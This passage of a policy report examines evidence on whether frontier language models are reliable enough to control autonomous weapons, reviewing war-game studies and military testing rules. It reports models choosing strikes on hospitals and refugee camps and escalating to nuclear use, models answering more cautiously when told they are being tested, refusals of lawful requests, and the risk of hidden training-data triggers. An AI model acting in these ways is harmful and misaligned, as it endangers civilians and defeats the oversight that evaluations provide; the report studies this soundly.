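Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1 in a simulated air war between six fictional countries. Each model ran 30 simulations, making the decisions for all six countries without needing human approval. Every country chose up to three actions a turn for 14 turns, from a menu of 30 that ranged from diplomatic messages to air strikes. The strikes included five on military targets, five on dual-use targets such as bridges and power stations, which serve both soldiers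 and civilians, and five on civilian targets, including a hospital and a refugee camp.

| Model | Simulations with a civilian strike | Civilian strikes per simulation | Dual-use strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 | 67% | 3.5 | 17.4 |
| GPT-4o | about a third | 1.5 | 16.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 17% | 0.9 | 14.8 |

Mistaken identity can't explain these results, including the orders to strike the hospital, because the menu identified every target.

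The six countries together made up to 252 choices per simulation, so even LLaMA picked a civilian target only about 1.4% of the time. Still, a small rate adds up over a whole war. The estimates are also imprecise. Gemini struck civilians in five of its 30 simulations, which is compatible with a true share as high as 32%. The only statistically significant difference in the number of civilian strikes was between LLaMA and Gemini.

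Drinkall also assigned each dual-use and civilian strike a casualty figure based on three real attacks, from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential city. The average for the strikes the models chose rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. A test that stopped early would therefore have made the models look more careful than they were.

The design may have encouraged aggression, as Drinkall acknowledges, because half of the available actions were strikes. Listing an attack on a refugee camp as an option also implies that such an attack is a normal move. Some of the strikes on dual-use targets might have been lawful, depending on what the attacker stood to gain. No human officers played the same game, so the results cannot show whether people would have done better.

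### Escalation in war games

Drinkall adapted the simulation from a 2024 experiment in which Rivera and colleagues had language models govern eight fictional countries to see whether the models would make conflicts worse. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that all five models escalated at first. Peaceful actions outnumbered hostile ones, but most of the models occasionally chose violent or nuclear attacks. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) describes the escalation as sudden and without a reliable pattern.

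Rivera's team used models that are long out of date, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2, but Xu and colleagues found much the same in 2025 with 12 newer models, including Claude 3.5 and o1.

Another 2024 study, by Lamparth and colleagues, compared language models with humans, which Drinkall's did not. National security experts and models made decisions in the same fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the scenario was framed, according to Payne's summary in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). The models were therefore poor substitutes for the experts, though nobody knows whose choices would have ended the crisis better.

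#### Nuclear crises

Payne ran 21 games in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers. Each turn, both sides chose an action at the same time, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The table gives the share of games in which each model reached each of three levels of escalation.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons or went further | Threatened a strategic nuclear strike or went further | All-out nuclear war |
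|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column is misleading about GPT-5.2. The simulation occasionally replaced a move with a more extreme one to imitate accidents, and these replacements caused both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars. It had chosen a final nuclear warning in one case and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other. Only Gemini started an all-out war deliberately, and only once. Each model played only 14 times, counting both sides when it played itself, so a single game changes a percentage by about seven points.

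The more useful result for a tester is that GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when the game had a deadline. It lost every open-ended game and used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of them. When there was a deadline, it used them in every game and won 75%. Anyone who had tested it only in open-ended games would have considered it the most restrained of the three models. The games with deadlines also had different plots, so Payne could not entirely separate the effect of time pressure from that of the story, but in either case the model's behaviour in one kind of crisis did not reliably predict its behaviour in another.

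The menu also had eight concessions, from a minimal one to complete surrender. No model chose any of them in any game, even when losing. This may be partly because every game ended with a winner and a loser, which gives a player little reason to concede.

#### Single decisions

Models escalated less when they were asked about one decision at a time. Jensen and colleagues wrote 151 nuclear-policy scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and varied which country the model was advising. They gave every version to eight models five times and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Threats were more common, and the share of answers that chose either a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models.

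Part of the difference from Payne's results comes from the number of turns. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, and a model with a 2% chance of using nuclear weapons at each turn would have a 28% chance of using them at least once. Payne's figures are much higher than that, and the rest of the difference may come from an opponent who hits back, the different options, or the different models. Whatever the cause, compounding a rate from single questions would have badly underestimated how often models used nuclear weapons in a long conflict.

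Jensen and colleagues also measured how often a model gave the same answer across five runs of a prompt. All five answers matched on only 43% of the escalation prompts. On 24%, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The researchers shuffled the options each time and set the temperature to 1, so a system configured for stability might vary less. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent, with five matching answers on 72% of prompts, but it also recommended nuclear use most often, so consistency alone doesn't show that a model is safe.

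Restraint on one subject also did not carry over to another. Gemini recommended no escalation in 58% of its answers about crises, the highest share of any model, but it declined to cooperate in 69% of its answers about arms control. Both subjects are part of nuclear policy, and the same people wrote the questions.

### Knowing the law and following it

A model that selects targets would need to know the law of armed conflict and its own rules of engagement. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested this knowledge with 519 multiple-choice questions based on US military documents. Average accuracy ranged from 81% for the small model Mistral 7B to 95% for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0. Questions about moral judgment and the treatment of detainees were among the hardest.

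Many of these questions only require the model to recognise a rule. In one example, an attack will probably kill 15 civilians and bring a significant military advantage. The correct answer is that the attack may proceed only if the expected harm is not excessive and the attackers take feasible precautions. The model does not have to decide whether 15 deaths would be excessive.

GPT-4o had one of the two best scores on this test, but it was also among the models that attacked civilian targets in Drinkall's simulations. A model can therefore identify the right rule in an exam and still break it when trying to win a simulated war. Johns and colleagues warn that high scores show competence on structured questions, not readiness for autonomous use.

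Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *WARBENCH*, asked for complete plans instead of multiple-choice answers. Nine models acted as tactical commanders in 136 scenarios, which the researchers adapted from conflicts since 1945 and stripped of names. Three military lawyers wrote checklists of what the law required, and three language models used the checklists to grade the plans. These are the results for six of the nine:

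| Model | Legal constraints respected | Scenarios refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.0% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 88.5% | 18.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.0% | 10.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 82.2% | 4.4% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 35.0% | 1.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 31.0% | 1.5% |

Claude Opus 4.6, which was current when Anthropic sued, broke about one legal constraint in 12. This may be the closest thing to a public test of Anthropic's reliability claim, though it covers plans written by the commercial model, not attacks by Claude Gov. Across all nine models, 38% of the violations were disproportionate force, 27% were attacks on protected sites such as hospitals, and 19% were indiscriminate attacks on civilians.

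The 92% is approximate. When the graders were checked on 27 scenarios, Claude and GPT-5.4 Pro agreed with human experts 92.6% of the time and DeepSeek 85.2%. The graders' mistakes were therefore about as common as the violations they were counting in Claude's plans. A majority vote may have corrected some of these mistakes, but all three graders were also among the models being tested.

#### Missing and contradictory reports

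Commanders rarely have complete information, so Li and colleagues repeated the scenarios with parts removed or falsified. They scored the tactical quality of each plan from 0 to 1. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.84 with full information, 0.74 when 40% of the sentences were missing and 0.52 when 60% were. Its score fell further, to 0.48, when 40% of the information was false and contradicted the rest.

Some decline was inevitable, since nobody plans well with most of the facts missing. The experiment had no human officers for comparison, so how much of the decline was due to the models is unknown. The way they failed is more worrying, because they tended to follow one of the conflicting reports and ignore the others, or to fall back on something simple such as the number of troops on each side. They generally did not become more cautious or ask for clarification. The drone above the trucks could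 likewise act on the one message that misidentifies a bus as a troop carrier.

#### Models small enough to carry

The better results came from models running in data centres. A drone that has lost its radio link can use only its onboard computer, so Li and colleagues also ran three small models on a gaming laptop, where each decision took about 27 to 31 seconds. Compressing the models made them faster, but even the most compressed versions met a five-second limit in fewer than 15% of the scenarios. Their behaviour also got much worse, with Llama-3.2-3B going from respecting 31% of the legal constraints to 7.5%.

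Small models and portable computers are improving quickly, so these figures will become outdated. But for now, a developer cannot assume that a jammed drone would behave like the frontier model in the test report.

A simple change, having the models write out their reasoning before deciding, raised compliance with the legal constraints by an average of 3.8 percentage points across five of them.

### Refusing lawful requests

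A weapon also fails if it refuses a lawful order. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) tested 31 public models on 221 questions written by US Army veterans. DeepSeek R1 answered the most, at 66.7%. Claude Opus 4.5 answered 39.2%, GPT-5.2 answered 4.2%, and GPT-5 Nano answered 1.5%. Some replies were neither answers nor refusals. Claude Sonnet 4.5 returned nothing for 12.8% of the questions, probably because a separate filter blocked the reply.

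The veterans had instructions to write realistic questions that a model might consider unsafe, so these are not refusal rates for ordinary military work. The researchers work for EdgeRunner AI, which makes language models for the military and so has a commercial interest in showing that general-purpose models refuse too much. By contrast, no model refused more than 1.7% of the legal questions in *ARMOR 2025*.

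The veterans' questions also test only whether a model refuses requests that their writers considered legitimate. A model that answered everything, including an order to shoot prisoners, would get a perfect score. To test whether a model can tell lawful orders from unlawful ones, testers would have to include both.

Some evidence suggests that current models refuse for other reasons. In the *WARBENCH* scenarios, GPT-5.4 Pro refused more than twice as often as Claude Opus 4.6 but broke the law more often when it did answer. The three closed commercial models refused scenarios based on the Arab-Israeli conflict, but no model refused equally violent ones from the former Soviet Union. GPT-5.2, which refused 95% of the veterans' questions, was quite willing to use nuclear weapons in Payne's games, perhaps because it treated them as fiction. An army could not rely on such refusals to stop an unlawful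 attack, or be sure that a lawful one would go ahead.

None of these figures apply to Claude Gov, which refuses less by design.

### Assigning interceptors to incoming threats

The most favourable result comes from a defensive task in *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making* (Autenrieb and Ostermann, 2025), in which GPT-4o-mini, a small and now outdated model, assigned ten interceptors to ten incoming threats. The interceptors stopped every threat before it reached any of the three defended sites. The model performed about as well as three conventional algorithms and took one or two seconds per decision. Nobody had to set the relative importance of distance, speed and danger in advance, and the researchers judged the model's choices to be consistent and easy to interpret.

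The result suggests that a language model can handle a narrow weapons task when the data are clean and the goal is clear, which makes it relevant to the missile-defence exception Michael described.

But this was a single simulated scenario. Even if the ten interceptions counted as ten independent trials, they would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%. The threats flew in straight lines towards their targets, and the model received exact figures for each one. Conventional guidance flew the interceptors, and other software checked every reply and could replace a faulty one. The model didn't make the first assignment. If a conventional algorithm did, a model that repeated the previous answer might have done nearly as well.

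The model also never had to distinguish legitimate targets from civilians, because everything flying towards the defended sites was hostile. Conventional algorithms performed as well, so the experiment gives a designer little reason to choose a language model for this job. Autenrieb and Ostermann plan to test threats that try to evade interception, where a more flexible system might have an advantage.

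### Whether simulated choices predict real ones

All these experiments assume that a model's behaviour in a simulation helps predict its behaviour in war. A recent experiment suggests that the wording of the test alone can greatly change a model's responses. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models to rate from 0 to 100 how willing they were to start a war. The scenarios differed in the chance of success, domestic support, economic cost, and the numbers of civilian and military victims. Half of the 12,800 prompts began with the extra sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values".

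With that sentence, average willingness fell from 20.7 to 7.3. Every model's willingness fell, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's went from 26.8 to almost zero. A developer who announced the purpose of its safety test would have measured about a third of the willingness the models showed otherwise.

The sentence also changed what the ratings depended on. The chance of success mattered most for 17 of the 20 models without it, but civilian victims mattered most for 12 once it was added. This was mainly because success and domestic support counted for less, and there was only weak evidence that civilian victims counted for more. An average score would therefore have been misleading about why the models looked safer.

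The experiment does not show that the models were deceiving anyone. The extra sentence mentions human values, which could reasonably change what a model considers, and Chupilkin cannot separate the effect of those words from the effect of mentioning a test. Most testers would also avoid announcing a test so obviously. The higher number may not be the better forecast, because a military system would have its own instructions, which neither prompt resembles.

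Other details also changed the models' answers. In the nuclear scenarios, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use 31% of the time when they advised North Korea but only 10% when they advised the United States. Sentences that described a threat to the country's survival and raised a strategic nuclear strike as an option increased the rate by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM, but had no significant effect on the other five models. Jensen and colleagues also cite a study in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English.

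Some of this variation is reasonable because countries have different nuclear doctrines. Pakistan threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack, while China has promised not to use nuclear weapons first, so their advisers should perhaps give different advice. But doctrine does not justify advice that changes with the language a model reasons in.

A fixed list of options can also distort the results. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of their prompts, the models chose it in 19% of the escalation answers. Most of those answers proposed combining the listed options or attaching conditions to them, so they stayed close to the original choices. Drinkall and Payne did not run a similar check.

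None of these studies compares a model's choices in a simulation with its choices in a real operation, so how well one predicts the other is unknown. Simulations could overstate or understate a model's reliability in real operations.

If a model bombs a labelled hospital in a simulation, its training does not reliably prevent it from giving such an order. Comparing models under identical conditions also shows how they differ, at least under those conditions. But a rate from a simulation, such as 17% or 67%, should not be expected to hold in a war. Testers of an actual weapon could get a closer estimate by using the exact instructions it would have in battle, varying everything else, and reporting the worst results along with the average.

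### What an autonomous attack would add

In nearly all these experiments, the model was given a description of the battlefield in words or numbers. The drone above the trucks would have to produce that description itself. If the model mistakes a school bus for a troop carrier, it could attack the children aboard even with perfect knowledge of the law.

The few public tests that include perception use specially trained models. *Tactical Decision for Multi-UGV Confrontation with a Vision-Language Model-Based Commander* (2025) describes a system that interpreted images and commanded unmanned ground vehicles in a simulated battle. It recognised the situation more accurately than a single vision-language model and decided about 25% faster. But it faced only two enemy strategies, both fixed in advance, whereas a real enemy would adapt. *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for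 MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026) studies the feasibility of training a similar model to identify targets in radar images. Neither study tests a general-purpose frontier model choosing whom to attack.

| What the drone must do | Closest public evidence | What the evidence leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise military vehicles in sensor images | Small studies of specially trained models | Frontier models, disguised targets, civilians among the vehicles |
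| Apply the law to each target | Written plans graded by Li and colleagues | Mistakes about what the target is |
| Decide in seconds without a radio link | Small models on a laptop | Frontier models on hardware that a drone could carry |
| Cope with an enemy who adapts | War games by Payne | Camouflage, jamming and false signals to sensors |
| Break off when the facts change | Little beyond civilian tests of agents | A civilian who appears after the attack has begun |

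The tasks also affect one another. A model that must decide in five seconds may not have time to write out the legal reasoning that improved its plans, and a model small enough to fit on the drone may be worse at recognising the trucks.

The experiments also lag behind the technology. The newest models tested, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, only rated their willingness to start imaginary wars. The only models that chose individual targets in Drinkall's simulations were already old by the time those newer models were tested. Newer models might do much better or fail in different ways.

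No public study appears to have tested a frontier model on the whole restricted use, from raw sensor data to the decision to fire, with no person approving the attack. The research papers of 2025 and 2026 cover parts of it. Armed forces and their contractors may have tested the whole task in secret.

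## How weapons are tested, and what a general-purpose model changes

If the Department wanted Claude to control an armed drone, the Department's rules would require many of the tests that no public study has run. Those rules suit weapons that are built to a written specification and seldom change. A frontier model has no such specification, and its developer may release a successor within months.

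### From requirements to a weapon in service

Weapon development begins with a list of requirements. For the drone above the trucks, officials might require that it find missile launchers at night within an agreed area, and that no more than one attack in a thousand hit anything else. Contractors test the parts, such as the camera and the radio, before assembling them.

Engineers then run the whole drone under controlled conditions and fix the faults they find. The Department calls this developmental testing. They also check that the drone meets its specification (verification) and that it does what its users need in realistic conditions (validation). If the specification doesn't cover smoke, a drone could pass verification but fail validation because it doesn't work in a burning village.

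In operational testing, soldiers from ordinary units use the weapon in conditions as close to war as the testers can arrange, often against people playing the enemy. Even if developmental tests show that the drone recognises a launcher, operational tests may then show that tired soldiers load the wrong map, or that the drone loses its position near another unit's jammer.

Military lawyers also review each new weapon. They ask whether a treaty bans it, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether soldiers can direct it at a military target. The last question is easy to answer for a rifle, but for a drone that chooses its own targets, the lawyers need to know how often it chooses wrongly and in what conditions. If testing leaves any of this out, the legal review is incomplete.

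Under Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense policy on autonomy, three senior officials must also approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before it enters service. The undersecretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions. The undersecretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the undersecretary for acquisition joins them for the second. Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic, is the undersecretary for research and engineering, so he would be one of the three people deciding whether to develop a drone controlled by a frontier model.

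Weapons exempt from senior approval include semi-autonomous weapons and supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles by shooting at equipment rather than people. The Phalanx gun is exempt when a sailor supervises it, but the drone would not be, because it searches for trucks with people in them.

Outsiders can't tell how strict the senior review is. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a 2019 Congressional Research Service report that found no weapon known to have gone through the review. When campaigners asked about this in January 2023, a defence official declined to discuss individual weapons. The deputy secretary can also waive the review for urgent military need. According to AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, the Department must now notify Congress within 30 days of any waiver under the directive and explain its reasons.

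### What Directive 3000.09 requires of the tests

The directive aims to prevent "unintended engagements", meaning the use of force against people or objects that commanders and operators did not intend to target. The term also includes civilian harm beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. Destroying a fuel tanker because the drone mistook it for a launcher is an unintended engagement, even if every part worked as its manufacturer promised.

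The Department's definition of "failure" is similarly broad and includes human error, jamming, decoys and unanticipated situations on the battlefield. A mistake in heavy snow would therefore count as a failure even if nobody had expected snow.

Testing must give sufficient confidence that the weapon will work against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". This standard is rightly demanding because an enemy will steer attacks towards the situations the testers left out. To meet it, testers would need a team that knows how the drone works and spends weeks trying to fool it. The drone must also complete each attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it has to break off or ask an operator.

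The public text requires failures to fall to "acceptable levels" while the weapon still does its job, but it does not specify an acceptable failure rate. The undersecretary for research and engineering oversees the setting of minimum thresholds. Anthropic also did not specify an acceptable failure rate when it called its models insufficiently reliable.

The US Defense Department softened the testing requirement in its directive on autonomous weapons in 2023. The 2012 version required measures that would "ensure" the weapon worked as intended, while the current one requires measures that "provide sufficient confidence" that it will, as Scharre (2023) noted for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. The new wording is more accurate, because no number of trials can ensure that a weapon will never fail. But it lets the approving officials decide how many trials without a failure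 are enough, whether 300 or 30,000.

The directive also requires testers to check that any change made after a weapon has passed its first operational tests has not degraded critical safety features. They must look for new "operating states" too, such as a new mode in which the weapon can fire. Each new state gets its own tests, and a change in how the weapon moves between states may require new operational tests of the whole system. The armed service that owns the weapon must watch for changes in the battlefield as well as in the design, because either can make old results unreliable.

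### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is an American system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. The Army had tested it for years and used it in one war before the 2003 invasion of Iraq. During the invasion, it twice misidentified a friendly aircraft as an enemy missile and shot it down. On March 23 it hit a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. On April 2 it hit a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot.

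The British Ministry of Defence published its board of inquiry's findings on the Tornado in 2004. Patriot's computer had classified the plane as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar. The board considered the classification criteria, which covered missiles from all over the world, much too broad for the threat from Iraq. The Tornado's identification device, which should have marked it as friendly, had probably failed. Much of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had little outside information. They had about a minute to decide, and their training had focused on generic threats rather than on threats specific to Iraq or on recognising false alarms.

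In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported on Patriot's wartime performance in Iraq. The system had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. But its designers had prepared for the wrong operational profile. Its largely automatic way of operating suited heavy missile attacks, whereas in Iraq there were few missiles and many friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, or more than 4,000 for each missile.

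Two shootdowns in 41,000 sorties is a rate of about one in 20,000. Testers would have needed about 61,000 simulated friendly flights without a shootdown to rule out a rate that high with 95% confidence. Many of the real flights never came near a Patriot battery, so the rate for those that did was higher, and fewer simulated flights near a battery might have been enough. Tests against missiles alone would not have revealed the problem, even if the system had intercepted every missile.

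Besides the missing tests, failure to act on a known problem also contributed. The Defense Science Board noted that the identification equipment had already performed poorly in many training exercises, and it was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.

Patriot's engineers could read and tighten the classification criteria that led the system to mistake the Tornado for a missile, but if a language model had made the same mistake, they would have had no such list to examine.

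### Changes to the rules in 2026

The Department of War's January strategy shortened the time available for tests without defining what the tests must show. The Department set a target of deploying new models within 30 days and created a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not set by statute. Directive 3000.09 is a policy, not a statute, so the board could arguably waive parts of it, although the directive gives the deputy secretary the power to waive senior reviews.

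The strategy makes how quickly a supplier can deliver its latest model, and how that model scores on new benchmarks of "objectivity", primary criteria for buying models, but does not give reliability the same status. The measures it requires for its leading projects are deployment speed and the length of operational cycles, and future funding is to depend mainly on how much people use a system and how it affects missions. An official who followed these incentives would have little reason to spend four months on tests.

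But parts of the strategy could help testers. One of its seven leading projects, Ender's Foundry, is meant to improve simulation. Officials who refuse a request for data from the Department's chief AI office must justify the refusal within seven days, and the office can order the release of data to cleared users with a valid purpose. Testers of the drone would need this kind of access to get recordings of past strikes.

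Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the strategy neither mentions nor repeals the directive. Human Rights Watch therefore went too far in reading the strategy as having "apparently removed" that requirement, but its concern has some basis. The strategy does not refer to human judgment, and it orders officials to bring all existing AI policy guidance into line with its own instructions, which are mostly about speed.

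A later order from President Trump, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), also implies that the directive survived. The order, dated June 5, gave Hegseth 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required him to review it every year. The deadline passed on September 3, but no replacement had become public by early December, so the 2023 version remains the latest available text. The Department must tell Congress about changes to the directive within 30 days but doesn't have to tell anyone else.

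The same memorandum calls for rigorous testing and for AI that is reliable, robust and controllable. It defines robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, including those outside the intended conditions. Officials had until October 3 to submit standard methods for testing national security AI, and the memorandum plans a test range if Congress funds it. It is therefore hard to predict how much the new directive will weaken or strengthen testing.

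A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth that he feared a rushed update would compress testing and lead to friendly fire. He added that an adversary might deliberately cause such an accident, for example by fooling a hastily fielded weapon into killing an ally's civilians so that the ally would expel American forces from its bases. Testers would then have to consider enemies who try to make the drone hit the wrong truck, as well as those who try to make it miss. In the same month, Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep humans in authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*).

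Other military documents have moved towards autonomy. A revised targeting doctrine, which the Pentagon approved without announcement in April, describes future systems in which AI initiates actions and people monitor them. It also says that future wars may require "completely autonomous systems", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A Pentagon official replied that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously and that a human is always involved in critical decisions. These statements can both be true, because the doctrine is about future systems and the official was describing current ones.

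### Who is left to test the weapons

Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 so that people who neither build nor buy weapons would judge whether the weapons work. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff from 94 to 46 and end its contractor support. He called some of its functions redundant and expected the cuts to save more than $300 million a year.

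The order mainly reduced the capacity for independent checking. It did not halve the number of testers, because the armed services' own test organisations run most operational tests. Under Directive 3000.09, the office oversees standards for realistic tests of autonomous weapons, approves the test plans of the largest projects, judges whether their weapons have met the standards, and helps decide when a change requires new tests. This last part of its work will grow if models change every few months.

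The Pentagon also has few people to advise on the safe use of AI. Its Responsible AI Division helps educate staff about AI guidelines across a department with more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October 14 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The GAO reported that the division had filled only three of its ten positions by February. The Pentagon was unlikely to fill the rest.

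GAO surveyed officials responsible for ten of those projects, some of which identify targets automatically. Six said their teams had identified risks in operational use. Four said the project's requirements did not match the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. Ten projects are a small sample, several were at an early stage, and most teams had taken at least initial steps to apply the principles. The three answers about monitoring are still a bad sign, because the directive requires monitoring of autonomous weapons.

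A GAO official quoted in *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025) said that problems in this area, including testing, had persisted for 35 years. GAO also found that 79 major weapons projects were expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver a first usable version, so Hegseth has a real problem to solve. A five-month test is a small part of those 12 years, but it is five times as long as the target for deploying a new model.

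### When one component is a general-purpose model

#### Nothing to verify against

Engineers can verify a radio by comparing it with its specification, which gives the frequencies it should receive and the temperatures it should withstand, but no document states what Claude should output for every image and order. Officials can specify how the drone as a whole should behave ("do not fire at a vehicle marked with a red cross"), and engineers can verify the conventional software around the model. To test the model, they have to rely mostly on validation, which means running many realistic trials and counting failures.

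A general-purpose model fits the directive poorly. The directive incorporates AI principles that require the Department's AI to have "explicit, well-defined uses" and to be tested within them. A general-purpose model has no such defined uses until the Department specifies them for the drone. The undersecretary for research and engineering is also responsible for concrete, testable requirements for the non-AI parts of autonomous weapons. For the AI, the undersecretary and the Department's chief AI officer must together turn the Department's ethical principles into testable requirements, and the chief AI officer issues guidance on testing. Requirements drawn from ethical principles need not include a limit on how often the model may confuse a tanker with a launcher.

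#### The prompt is part of the weapon

A model's behaviour depends on the software around it. The drone's model would receive a standing prompt with its orders and rules, a set of commands it can issue, and perhaps a list of vehicles from a separate image detector. In Chupilkin's experiment, adding one sentence about testing cut the average willingness to start a war by almost two thirds. An officer who rewrites a paragraph of the prompt could therefore change the weapon as much as a mechanic who replaces a part.

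Test results therefore apply to a whole configuration of model, prompt, tools and settings. Weapons engineers already record the configuration of other components. Under a Department rule in force since September 8, software developers must also record which AI models and versions they used to produce or test code, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. People must also review and approve AI-written changes to safety-critical functions. The rule covers models that help build a weapon's software, but a record of versions would be at least as useful for a model that runs inside the weapon.

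The directive covers weapon systems, and a language model that ranks targets on a server may not meet the definition of one. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the software that combines sensor data and selects targets should be treated as a weapon in its own right. If the Department accepted this, the model would need testing even when a conventional missile delivers the explosive.

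#### Training data the tester cannot see

The directive calls for data sources that relevant personnel can inspect and explain. Military testers generally cannot inspect the training data of a commercial frontier model because its developer keeps the data secret for commercial reasons. They therefore do not know whether the data includes the videos they want to use as tests, or whether it has hardly any pictures of a certain enemy truck. They also cannot search it for material that someone planted to make the model misbehave when a particular phrase or symbol appears in its input.

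Faults are also harder to correct in a weapon that uses a general-purpose model. Before a weapon enters service, testers must show that the Department can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. The Department could change the drone's prompt or block certain shots within hours, but if the fault is in the model, the developer may have to train a new one, and the corrected drone then needs new tests.

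### Retesting after every new model

Suppose that the drone completes 3,000 realistic trials without a failure, which rules out a failure rate above 0.1% with 95% confidence. Four months later the developer releases a better model, and it goes on releasing one every four months. The 3,000 trials are direct evidence only about the drone with its original model. The Department could respond in four ways:

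| Response to each new model | Trials per year | Highest failure rate compatible with clean tests of the model in use |
|---|---|---|
| Install it and repeat all the trials | 9,000 | 0.1% |
| Install it and run 300 trials | 900 | 1% |
| Install it without new trials | 0 | 100% |
| Keep the original model | 0 | 0.1%, if conditions have not changed |

If the trials are real flights and the range can manage 20 a day, 3,000 trials would take 150 days, and the next model would arrive before testing of the current one was finished. Meeting the 30-day target would take 100 flights a day.

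A good simulator could run all 3,000 trials in a night. The testers could reuse the same scenarios, as long as nobody had used them to train the new model or adjust its prompt. They would also have to avoid repeating the test until something passes. A drone that fails in 0.1% of attacks has about a 5% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. If the testers try 20 slightly different prompts, each with that failure rate, and the results are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass, even though it is no safer than the others.

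Installing the new model without trials is risky, though tempting because new models are usually better. In Li and colleagues' office tasks, GPT-6 Astra did worse than the older GPT-5.4 in four areas out of five. Small risks also accumulate. If each update has a 2% chance of introducing a dangerous fault, the chance that at least one of nine updates over three years does so is about 17%. The predecessor's success is still a reason for some optimism, which the 100% in the table doesn't reflect because it counts only tests of the new model itself.

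Keeping the original model is the easiest way to ensure that the test evidence still applies, and the Department can do it. A deployed Claude model does not change by itself, and the White House memorandum requires contracts or other measures to stop suppliers from materially modifying a system without the government's approval. But keeping the same model gives the enemy more time to learn what fools the drone. It also conflicts with the January strategy, in which Hegseth wrote that the Department cannot work with models that are "months or years old".

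The current rules do not settle which response is right. The directive's requirement to test new operating states makes sense for a gun with modes such as standby, search and fire, but a new language model could change which trucks a drone chooses without changing any of the drone's modes. Senior officials must approve a modified weapon again if its algorithms "substantially differ" from those they approved, but the directive does not say whether a new version of the same company's model meets that standard.

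Hegseth's September 28 memorandum on counter-drone weapons shows how a military might speed up its reviews. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, the services may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates new risk, and lawyers should finish their reviews within ten days of receiving the information they need. Officials can also give interim approval when tests suggest that the risk is low or manageable. These rules are reasonable for a jammer that has not changed. If officials extended them to weapons that run on frontier models, they should treat a new model as a material change until tests show otherwise, because nobody can tell from the version number what has changed.

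### What the developer and the military can each test

The developer and the military each lack information the other has. Anthropic has Claude's training data and can examine what happens inside the model. It can compare successive versions, train altered copies to find the cause of a fault, and check whether Claude behaves differently when it recognises a test. The Department has the drone, the sensor recordings, the rules of engagement, secret information about enemy disguises, and soldiers who can use the weapon in a trial.

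One could argue that the developer doesn't need to test the model because the military will. A chip maker doesn't have to fire a missile before selling chips to a missile company. Directive 3000.09 makes the armed services responsible for testing the finished weapon, and only those tests show how the model works with its camera, prompt and crew. The military also has no commercial reason to overstate the model's reliability. On this view, Anthropic's admission that it never tested Claude for autonomous warfare is irrelevant, because the military was always responsible for that testing.

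The argument is right about the final decision. If the drone passed enough realistic trials run by the Department against a determined opposing team, the results would count for more than anything Anthropic could measure in its own offices. They could show that Anthropic's doubts were mistaken.

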